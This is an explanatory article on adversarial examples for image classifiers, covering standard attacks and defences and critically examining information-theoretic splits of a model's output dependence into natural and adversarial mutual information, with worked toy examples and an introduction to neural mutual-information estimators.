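# Information-theoretic accounts of adversarial examples: how much a model's output depends on natural and on adversarial input patterns

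## Adversarial examples and mutual information

An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, plus a small perturbation chosen to make a machine-learning model err. To a person, the perturbed photograph usually looks the same as the original. Most research on the problem measures accuracy, the share of perturbed images that the model still labels correctly. A smaller line of work uses mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures how much one variable depends on another. The model's output for a perturbed image depends partly on the original image and partly on the perturbation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring these two dependences separately, then training a network to depend more on the image and less on the perturbation.

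### Attacks and budgets

An image classifier takes an image and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. An attacker tries to give another class the largest logit by changing the image within a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change.

The most common budget, called an L∞ budget, caps the change to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the usual cap is 8/255. Digital images typically store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. Other attacks use an L2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

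*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why changing each pixel value by eight levels, or 8/255 of its range, can be enough to fool a model. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. If a model's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, an attacker who shifts each one by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score adds 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size don't follow this pattern, so they mostly cancel out: if all the weights are equally large, they typically move the score by less than twice the size of one weight.

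Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and ε the maximum perturbation size. The method is fast because it takes a single step, but it relies on the gradient at the clean image still pointing in the right direction when the perturbation reaches size ε.

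Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not make that assumption. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the total change whenever it exceeds the allowed size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack.

Both the one-step attack and PGD can start at the clean image or at a random point within the budget. If the attack starts at the clean image, the same image, label and network always produce the same perturbation. With a random start, two runs on one image can produce quite different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The final losses were tightly bunched but the perturbations were far apart, so one image has many different perturbations that are about equally harmful.

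### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, it would be measured against the worst perturbation within the budget, but nobody can search all allowed perturbations for a large network, so the measured figure can be too high if the attack is weak. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With the same perturbation budget for every attack, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% against PGD with twenty steps.

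A gradient-based attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence where the gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. This kind of apparent robustness, where harmful perturbations exist but the attack does not find them, is called gradient obfuscation.

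Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. A third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, whereas a white-box attack has full access to the network's weights. Obfuscating the gradients therefore does not protect against Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

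AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test for new defences, and the field has largely adopted it as one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score more than 120 defence models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used RobustBench as its testbed. A defence that performs well against PGD but much worse against AutoAttack therefore deserves suspicion.

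### Adversarial training

The most durable defence is also the most direct one. Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation δ within the budget. The defender looks for weights that minimize this worst-case loss. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum. For the CIFAR-10 network above, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each, within a budget of eight.

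Training a network on random noise instead of adversarial examples does not protect it from attack. In experiments on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples. A larger version of the network, trained on adversarial examples, misclassified 17.9%. Control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

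PGD makes training several times slower, so people kept returning to the one-step attack, for which the random start matters a lot. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with one-step attacks at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 0.00% when the training attack started from the clean image and 44.01% when it started from a random point. The network trained without the random start had learned to resist only one narrow type of perturbation.

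*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, rather than because it makes perturbations more varied. The gradient at the starting point is a better guide over short distances. The benefit fades as the perturbation budget grows. At 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy against PGD, while training with PGD reached 30.65%.

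TRADES and MART are two variants of adversarial training that are often used for comparison. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, which trains for accuracy on clean inputs and penalizes changes in the prediction under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduces MART, which gives extra weight to training examples that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

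### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before seeing its value. For a variable A that takes the value a with probability p(a), the entropy is

H(A) = Σ p(a) log (1/p(a))

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A label equally likely to be any of ten classes has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0.

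Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

*A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains mutual information with a message that Alice sends and Bob receives imperfectly. H(A) is the information in Alice's message, H(A|B) is the part Bob still lacks after receiving it, and the mutual information is the part he received.

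Suppose a label is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", and a model's prediction agrees with it 90% of the time for either animal. Before the prediction arrives, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Afterwards one option has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits

The mutual information between the label and the prediction is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, or about 0.368 nats. It would be zero if the prediction agreed with the label only half the time.

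Now suppose the prediction agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the mutual information is again 0.531 bits. The model is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because anyone who knows it is usually wrong can reverse its answers. Mutual information measures how strongly the prediction and the label depend on each other, not how often they agree.

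Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;B) = I(B;A). It is never negative, it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and for variables like these labels it cannot exceed the entropy of either one. Unlike a correlation coefficient it picks up any kind of relationship, linear or not. For variables that vary continuously, as logits do, the definition uses probability densities:

I(A;B) = ∫∫ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] da db

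The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Nobody knows these densities for real photographs, so researchers studying image classifiers have to rely on estimates, usually from a second neural network.

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the information that A and B share once C is already known:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

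Knowing C can raise or lower the mutual information between A and B. If A, B and C are three copies of the same coin toss, A and B share 1 bit, but they share nothing given C, because C already determines both. If instead A and B are two independent tosses, each scored 0 or 1, and C is their total, A and B share nothing until C is known. When the total is 1, A determines B, and averaged over all possible totals they share half a bit. The second case matters here because a perturbed image is also a sum, of the original image and the perturbation.

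The data processing inequality says that processing cannot create information. If A influences C only by way of B, then

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B)

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that this holds whether the step from B to C is deterministic or random. For example, a classifier's final prediction cannot carry more information about the true label than its logits do, and the logits cannot carry more than the image.

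### Two sources of dependence

Let X be the clean image, N the perturbation, X̃ = X + N the perturbed image that the classifier receives, and Z the classifier's output, for which Zhou and colleagues use the logits. All four are random variables whose values come from drawing an image at random from the data and attacking it.

An error count shows only whether Z led to the right label. Suppose a network labels a perturbed image of a cat as a dog. The perturbation may have obscured the cat's features, so that "dog" is little better than a guess, or it may contain a pattern that the network reliably classifies as a dog, so that the output depends strongly on that pattern. Either case counts as one mistake, although the two failures might need different repairs.

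Zhou and colleagues objected that I(X̃;Z), the standard mutual information between input and output, does not separate the output's dependence on two patterns in the perturbed image. The natural pattern comes from X and supports the right answer, while the adversarial pattern comes from N and favours a wrong one. An output that closely follows either pattern will have high standard mutual information, so training a network to raise it could strengthen the wrong dependence. They therefore proposed measuring I(X;Z) and I(N;Z) separately, which they called natural and adversarial mutual information. By the data processing inequality, neither can exceed I(X̃;Z), because X and N affect the output only through their sum, X̃.

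A toy problem from Zhang and colleagues helps to show why a single number is not enough. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate between positive and negative in strips exactly as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. The best classifier for clean points makes no errors on them but gets every point wrong under attack. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it is the more robust of the two. It achieves low dependence on the perturbation N by ignoring its input, so its output shares no information with the clean input either.

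Mutual information had also been used in representation learning, where researchers trained networks without labels by making the output as informative as possible about the input. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, applied the idea to robustness two years before Zhou and colleagues. They liked that the measure needs no labels and does not depend on scale. Dividing a network's features by a large constant can make them look more stable when stability is measured only by how far they move under attack, but it does not change the mutual information.

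Adversarial training pushes a network towards correct answers on perturbed images without measuring what those answers depend on. Zhou and colleagues also hoped that measuring this dependence could provide an extra training signal. A high I(X;Z) would not by itself mean that the network is relying on the cat, because the output might depend on the clean image through the colour of the sofa.

Treating X and N as separate sources is also a problem, because the attacker computes N from X. The two variables are therefore dependent, and the output may share some of the same information with both the perturbation and the clean image.

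## Splitting a model's dependence into natural and adversarial parts

The natural and adversarial mutual information, I(X;Z) and I(N;Z), do not generally add up to the standard mutual information, I(X̃;Z). Their sum double-counts any information about the output Z that the clean image X and the perturbation N share, and it omits any that they provide only in combination. Zhou and colleagues started from an exact equation with correction terms and argued that the corrections are small enough to drop. For an ordinary classifier, one correction is exactly zero, but the other can be as large as I(N;Z).

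### The exact equation

The correction for overlap is the interaction information of the three variables:

I(X;N;Z) = I(N;Z) − I(N;Z|X)

This is the part of N's information about Z that disappears once X is known. It is symmetric in the three variables, so it also equals I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|N) and I(X;N) − I(X;N|Z). It is positive when X and N carry overlapping information about Z, and negative when knowing one of them makes the other more informative about Z. For example, it is −½ bit when X and N are independent fair coin tosses and Z is the number of heads.

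To derive the equation, suppose someone learns X first and N afterwards. What they learn about Z in total is

I(X,N;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z|X)

By the definition of interaction information, the last term is I(N;Z) − I(X;N;Z), so

I(X,N;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z) − I(X;N;Z)

The left side is the information in the pair (X, N), but the classifier receives only their sum, X̃. Both kinds of information start from the same uncertainty about Z:

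I(X,N;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X,N)

I(X̃;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X̃)

Subtracting one line from the other gives the difference between them, and substituting that into the previous equation gives Theorem 1 of Zhou and colleagues:

I(X̃;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z) + [H(Z|X,N) − H(Z|X̃)] − I(X;N;Z)

Nothing in the derivation uses the fact that X̃ = X + N. The equation holds for any four random variables with finite entropies, so it is bookkeeping rather than a finding about adversarial examples. The substantive claim is the approximation that Zhou and colleagues drew from it:

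I(X̃;Z) ≈ I(X;Z) + I(N;Z)

The split assumes that the interaction term is small and that the two conditional entropies are nearly equal. Zhou and colleagues note in a later version of the paper that they corrected an error in the published version, but the note does not identify the error.

### The entropy difference is zero

Zhou and colleagues defended the assumption about entropies by considering whether X and N can be recovered from their sum, X̃. If they can, X̃ contains the same information as the pair, so the two entropies are equal. They conceded that precise recovery is hard, but concluded that the difference between the entropies "may tend to be small" because the defender generates the perturbations during training and so knows both parts.

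The assumption is safer than this argument implies, because it doesn't require recovering X and N from X̃. A classifier that receives only X̃ produces the same output, or the same distribution of outputs if it has internal randomness, however X̃ came about. Once X̃ is known, also knowing X and N gives no more information about Z, so H(Z|X,N) = H(Z|X̃) exactly. The two could differ only if Z depended on X or N by some other route, for instance if a defence also had access to the clean image.

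The mutual information between a network's input and its logits can be infinite if the network has no internal randomness and the logits are treated as continuous real numbers. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) discusses this problem, which researchers had already raised about measuring information inside deterministic networks. There, the mutual information is either infinite or constant, so it cannot change as the network learns. Computers store images and logits with finite precision, so the entropies of the stored values are finite. The examples below all use variables with a few possible values, where the problem doesn't arise.

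With the entropy terms gone, the exact relation is

I(X̃;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z) − I(X;N;Z)

and the approximation is only as good as the assumption about the interaction term.

### The interaction term is not small

Zhou and colleagues used a Venn diagram to argue that the dependence of the perturbation N on the image X does little harm. Each circle's area represents a variable's entropy, and the overlap between two circles represents their mutual information. The circles for X and N overlap heavily because the attacker computes N from X. But a prediction is either right or wrong, they reasoned, and the natural and adversarial patterns have opposite effects on it. The output's circle should therefore overlap a lot with X and little with N, or the other way round, so the area common to all three circles would be small.

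This reasoning applies a fact about single predictions to averages. Each prediction is either right or wrong, but entropy and mutual information describe the whole distribution of images, and an output can be wrong every time and still be perfectly predictable from the clean image. The diagram also rules out one of the two cases for many attacks. If the attack is deterministic, as PGD is when it starts at the clean image, X determines N. (The attack also uses the correct label, but in a standard dataset each image has only one.) The circle for N then lies inside the circle for X, so an output that overlaps heavily with N must overlap at least as heavily with X, and all of its overlap with N is common to the three circles.

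In symbols, once X is known there is nothing left to learn from N, so I(N;Z|X) = 0. The interaction term then equals I(N;Z), and the exact relation becomes

I(X̃;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z) − I(N;Z) = I(X;Z)

The standard mutual information consists entirely of natural information. The sum of natural and adversarial information exceeds it by I(N;Z), because I(X;Z) already includes all the information the perturbation carries about the output. This holds for every classifier, robust or not. Under a deterministic attack, any gap between estimates of I(X̃;Z) and I(X;Z) must therefore come from estimation error.

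A one-number "image" makes the double counting concrete. Let x be 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and let the classifier return the sign of its input, which is always correct on clean data. The attacker adds n = −sign(x):

- If x = 0.5, then n = −1, the perturbed input is −0.5 and the output is negative.
- If x = −0.5, then n = 1, the perturbed input is 0.5 and the output is positive.

Any one of x, n or x̃ determines the output, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the output's mutual information with each is 1 bit. The approximation gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits, but an output with two possible values can't share more than 1 bit with anything. Subtracting the interaction term, which is also 1 bit, gives the correct value of 1 bit. The natural information is as high as it can be, even though the classifier is wrong every time.

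### What a random start changes

With a random start, N can contain information about the output that X does not, so I(N;Z|X) can be above zero. If the network itself is deterministic, this term equals H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the image but not the starting point.

The remaining uncertainty, H(Z|X), depends on what counts as the output Z. If Z is the predicted class and every start on a given image leads to the same wrong class, H(Z|X) is zero and the double counting returns in full, even if the perturbations are far apart. If Z is the full set of logits, two starts that produce slightly different scores count as different outputs, so H(Z|X) can be large even if the prediction never changes.

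The one-number example can be extended to show the effect. Suppose the attack fails from some share of its random starts and returns n = 0, which leaves the classifier correct. In all other cases it adds −sign(x) as before. The quantities, in bits, are:

| Share of starts that fail | I(X;Z) | I(N;Z) | Their sum | Interaction term | True I(X̃;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
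| 10% | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

In the 10% row, the output has the opposite sign to the image nine times out of ten, so the image carries 0.53 bits about the output, the same as in the cat-and-dog example with 90% agreement. The perturbation carries 0.9 bits, because it determines the output when it is 1 or −1, and when it is 0 the output is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

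The approximation is accurate at 25% because two effects almost cancel. The image and perturbation still share some information about the output, and they provide other information only jointly. This is not the reason Zhou and colleagues gave. With a few more failures, the sum falls well below the true value. A random start therefore doesn't make the interaction term small in general, and it can change the term's sign.

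### Independence does not make the split exact

If the trouble is that N depends on X, one might hope that an independent perturbation would solve it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, made this claim while justifying a method for training vision transformers, a type of image network. Their network encodes a perturbed image into a compressed representation, from which a second network reconstructs the clean image. During training they penalise the mutual information between the perturbed image and the representation. In the notation used here, with the representation as Z, they assumed "for simplicity" that X and N are independent and wrote

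I(X̃;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z)

as an exact equality. From this they argued that the penalty removes only adversarial information. Good reconstruction keeps I(X;Z) high, so if the total falls, the fall must come from I(N;Z).

Independence means that I(X;N) = 0. The interaction term, which equals I(X;N) − I(X;N|Z), is then −I(X;N|Z), and the exact relation becomes

I(X̃;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z) + I(X;N|Z)

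The sum can no longer be too large, but it can be too small. It is exact only if X and N remain independent given Z. Usually they do not, because learning something about the sum of two variables makes them dependent.

The extreme case is parity. Let X and N be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1, and let Z record whether their sum X̃ is odd. Given X alone, the sum is still equally likely to be odd or even, and the same is true given N alone, so I(X;Z) and I(N;Z) are both 0. But X̃ determines Z, so I(X̃;Z) is 1 bit, and the claimed equality fails because 1 ≠ 0 + 0.

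The equality also fails for a network that copies its input, so the failure is not limited to functions like parity, which may seem too contrived to matter for images. With the same two bits and Z = X̃, the output is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing either bit reduces this to 1 bit, so each provides half a bit of information about the output. The two parts therefore add up to 1 bit, while the output's actual dependence on the input is 1.5 bits.

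Information theorists call the missing amount synergy, the information that two variables provide only jointly. Westphal and colleagues illustrate it with the same parity function, usually called XOR. They compare functions of an input and independent noise by taking the information the two provide jointly and subtracting what each provides alone. The claimed equality sets this difference to zero. They also trained image networks of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10, with random crops and flips as the noise, and estimated I(N;Z|X) as a share of the total information. Networks with a higher share tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.79). That share includes the information the noise provides alone as well as the synergy, and crops and flips are not attacks, so the size of the synergy under attack is still unknown.

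In a footnote, Xu and colleagues call the independence assumption mild in certain scenarios, such as universal perturbations, which are single patterns that each fool a network on many different images. If the attacker adds the same pattern every time, X and N are independent and the equality holds because N is a constant. A constant has no entropy, so I(N;Z) is zero even if the pattern makes every prediction wrong, and a penalty has no adversarial information to remove. If the attacker instead picks at random among several universal patterns, N carries information, and synergy can break the equality again.

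Xu and colleagues' own training method doesn't fit the assumption either, because it computes a separate perturbation for each image, starting from a random point and moving in the direction that makes reconstruction worse. The equation and its footnote are the same in the August 2024 version and the latest one, and the argument around them does not address cases like parity.

Part of their conclusion can be saved without additivity. Because the representation depends only on X̃ and on random choices unrelated to X and N, the chain rule gives

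I(X̃;Z) − I(X;Z) = I(N;Z|X)

whether or not X and N are independent. Lowering the total while holding the natural part fixed therefore does lower what the perturbation adds to the image. When X and N are independent, I(N;Z|X) is at least as large as I(N;Z), so pushing it down also limits the adversarial information. For a deterministic attack the difference is zero from the start. The penalty and the reconstruction target then pull the same quantity in opposite directions, and whatever good the penalty does needs another explanation.

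### Redefining the patterns by bit position

In *F²AT*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to make the split work by redefining the two patterns. They noticed that perturbations mostly disturb the low-order bits of pixel values, where people hardly see a difference. They therefore divided each perturbed image into its upper bits, which they call the natural pattern, and its lower bits, the perturbed pattern. The two still add up to the perturbed image, so Theorem 1 applies.

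This makes the entropy terms behave as Zhou and colleagues hoped, because reading the image's bits recovers both patterns. The interaction term is harder to determine. Qian and colleagues argue that it is close to zero, using a condition under which the perturbed pattern shares little information with the network's features. A small I(N;Z) prevents a large positive interaction term, but the term can still be large and negative, as the parity example shows.

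Bit position is also an imperfect guide to where a pattern came from. In eight-bit binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000. If the cut falls in the middle, an attacker who raises a pixel from 127 to 128, the smallest possible change, moves the pixel's natural pattern from 112 to 128 and its perturbed pattern from 15 to 0. The lower bits of an untouched photograph also contain real detail such as texture. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a strict separation is difficult and offer bit slicing as a practical substitute.

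### Robust and non-robust features

Zhou and colleagues divide a perturbed image by origin, into the part that came from the camera and the part the attacker added. They cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) for the idea that the adversarial pattern flips the prediction. But that paper makes a different division, and its main experiment makes the division by origin look less natural.

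For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. They give the definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on clean images:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ allowed for each image:

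average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on clean images, but an attack removes or reverses that correlation. Ordinary training favors useful features regardless of robustness, so a network will learn both robust and non-robust ones.

A simplified case of a Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse shows how a feature can be both informative and fragile. Suppose two measurements distinguish cats from dogs. Measurement A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right answer about 84% of the time. Measurement B averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives B 200 times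 the weight of A. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.04, A hardly changes, but B for cats can be shifted to exactly the values that dogs have. The score of a typical cat then falls from +5 to about −3, and the classifier answers "dog". Its use of B is still correct, because a negative B is evidence for "dog" in nearly every unperturbed case.

To find out whether real perturbations contain evidence of this sort, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

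1. They took each training image and chose a target class for it.
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network assign the image to the target class.
3. They replaced the correct label with the target class. To a person, the result is a picture of a dog labelled "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, unperturbed images with correct labels.

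They made two versions. In the random version, the target had nothing to do with the original class, so the visible content of the image gave almost no help in predicting the new label. In the fixed version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would learn to give wrong answers on the test. The test accuracies were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
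|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, even though a person would have called almost all of their training labels wrong. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class and help to identify it.

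In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and rebuilt each training image from an unrelated starting image, adjusting the pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. This keeps the features that the robust network uses and scrambles the rest. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without any attacks, and it had good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with a non-robust source network, the new network again had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

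The same account explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, whose perturbations were all made for a single source network. The source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

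### Replies to the features account

Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations in the random-target set also leak a little robust information about the target class, enough to give some test accuracy on its own. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and describe it as small. It is less likely to explain the 43.7% test accuracy in the fixed version, where the robust features point towards the wrong answer. Goh also showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that such features could not have produced the test accuracies they observed.

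Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. They don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. So some perturbations contain no real evidence for the wrong class. This is consistent with the argument of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only that many perturbations contain such evidence. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction by separating "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of network weights, from examples that add or remove features of the data.

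Others have asked what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them are entangled with features that people recognise. A network might respond to a small, informative part of a robust feature, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can alter with a small change to the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of usefulness. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model could learn good general representations from them alone, and it concludes that this is not the case. Neither objection overturns the result on relabelled images, but both make it less clear that the perturbations contain separate, hidden evidence about the class.

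The relabelling experiment complicates the split by origin in two ways. First, a perturbation can carry real evidence for the wrong class, so a network that ignores all such evidence also loses evidence that helps it on clean images. Second, the natural pattern also contains non-robust features, which support the right class. A network that relies only on these features may have high natural information and still be very easy to fool. Raising I(X;Z) therefore rewards dependence on the clean image whether or not the features used are robust.

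### What the split is still good for

I(X;Z) and I(N;Z) are each well defined, even though they don't add up to the model's total dependence on its input. The training method of Zhou and colleagues raises an estimate of I(X;Z) and lowers an estimate of I(N;Z), and it doesn't need their sum. The method therefore loses a justification when the approximation fails, but it could still work.

The chain rule gives two parts that do add up, I(X;Z) for the image and I(N;Z|X) for the perturbation, but their sizes depend on which is counted first. Counting the image first gives a deterministic attack no share. Counting the perturbation first gives I(N;Z) to the attack and I(X;Z|N) to the image, which may then get nothing. A CIFAR-10 perturbation consists of 3,072 numbers computed from one image, and two test images are very unlikely to receive exactly the same one. Someone with unlimited computing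 power could therefore identify the image from its perturbation and work out the output from the image.

In that situation, I(X;Z), I(N;Z) and I(X̃;Z) have the same exact value over the test set, and no training could raise one while lowering another. Estimates of them can still differ, because the neural network that produces them can't match every perturbation to its image and detects only the links between perturbation and output that it can learn. Those links may be more useful for a defender to measure. A simple, repeated link, such as a texture that reliably turns the answer to "dog", is a plausible target for training, while a link that exists only because each perturbation identifies its image is not. On this reading, natural and adversarial information describe what a particular estimator can detect in X and in N, so their values depend on the estimator.

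## Estimating mutual information with neural networks

The measured values of natural and adversarial information may depend partly on the estimator. Zhou and colleagues train two neural estimators, one for the natural pattern and one for the adversarial pattern. For something as simple as two coin tosses, mutual information can be estimated without a neural network, by counting how often each combination of outcomes occurs and putting the frequencies into the definition. To do the same for photographs, we would have to divide the possible images and outputs into cells, and there would be far too many cells. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only be "dark" or "bright", there would be 2^3072 kinds of image, a number with 925 digits, while the standard training set has 50,000 images.

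Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) state the problem generally in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If each value ranges over a width A, and the finest detail in the distribution has width a, the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where K is the total number of dimensions. Methods that use distances between neighbouring samples avoid fixed cells, but they also often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

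With too few samples, counting is badly biased as well as noisy. Suppose each of 50,000 images falls in its own cell, and so does each set of logits. Each image then seems to determine its output perfectly, and the estimated mutual information is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. The estimate would be the same if the logits were random numbers unrelated to the images.

### Matched and shuffled pairs

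Neural estimators train a second network, the critic, to distinguish real input-output pairs from shuffled pairs, which combine an input from one draw with an output from another. This avoids modelling the distribution of images. If the input and output are unrelated, real and shuffled pairs look the same. The more easily a critic can distinguish them, the more the input and output depend on each other.

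The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence makes this exact. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over draws from P. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the divergence between matched and shuffled pairs:

I(A;B) = KL( p(a,b) ‖ p(a) p(b) )

A formula by Donsker and Varadhan turns this divergence into a maximisation over all critics T, where T(a,b) is the score for a pair:

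I(A;B) = maximum over T of [ average of T over matched pairs − ln( average of e^T over shuffled pairs ) ]

The first term rewards high scores for real pairs, and the second penalises high scores for shuffled ones. Adding a constant to every score does not increase the estimate, because it raises both terms by the same amount. The best critic is the logarithm of p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b)), plus any constant. Every other critic gives a value below the true mutual information.

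We can apply the formula to the earlier example, in which a prediction agrees with a cat-or-dog label 90% of the time. Agreeing pairs make up 90% of matched pairs and 50% of shuffled ones, so the best score for them is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. For disagreeing pairs it is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The average score over matched pairs is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368, and the average of e^T over shuffled pairs is 1. The estimate is therefore 0.368 − ln 1 = 0.368 nats, the same as before. A cruder critic that scores agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0 gives only 0.280 nats.

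Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, used a neural network as the critic. Their estimator, MINE, works as follows when A is an image and B a classifier's output:

1. Draw a batch of images and run them through the classifier, which gives a batch of matched pairs.
2. Shuffle the outputs within the batch, so that images are paired with other images' outputs.
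3. Score both sets of pairs with the critic and compute the Donsker-Varadhan expression.
4. Change the critic's weights by a small step in the direction that raises the expression.
5. Repeat with new batches until the value stops rising.

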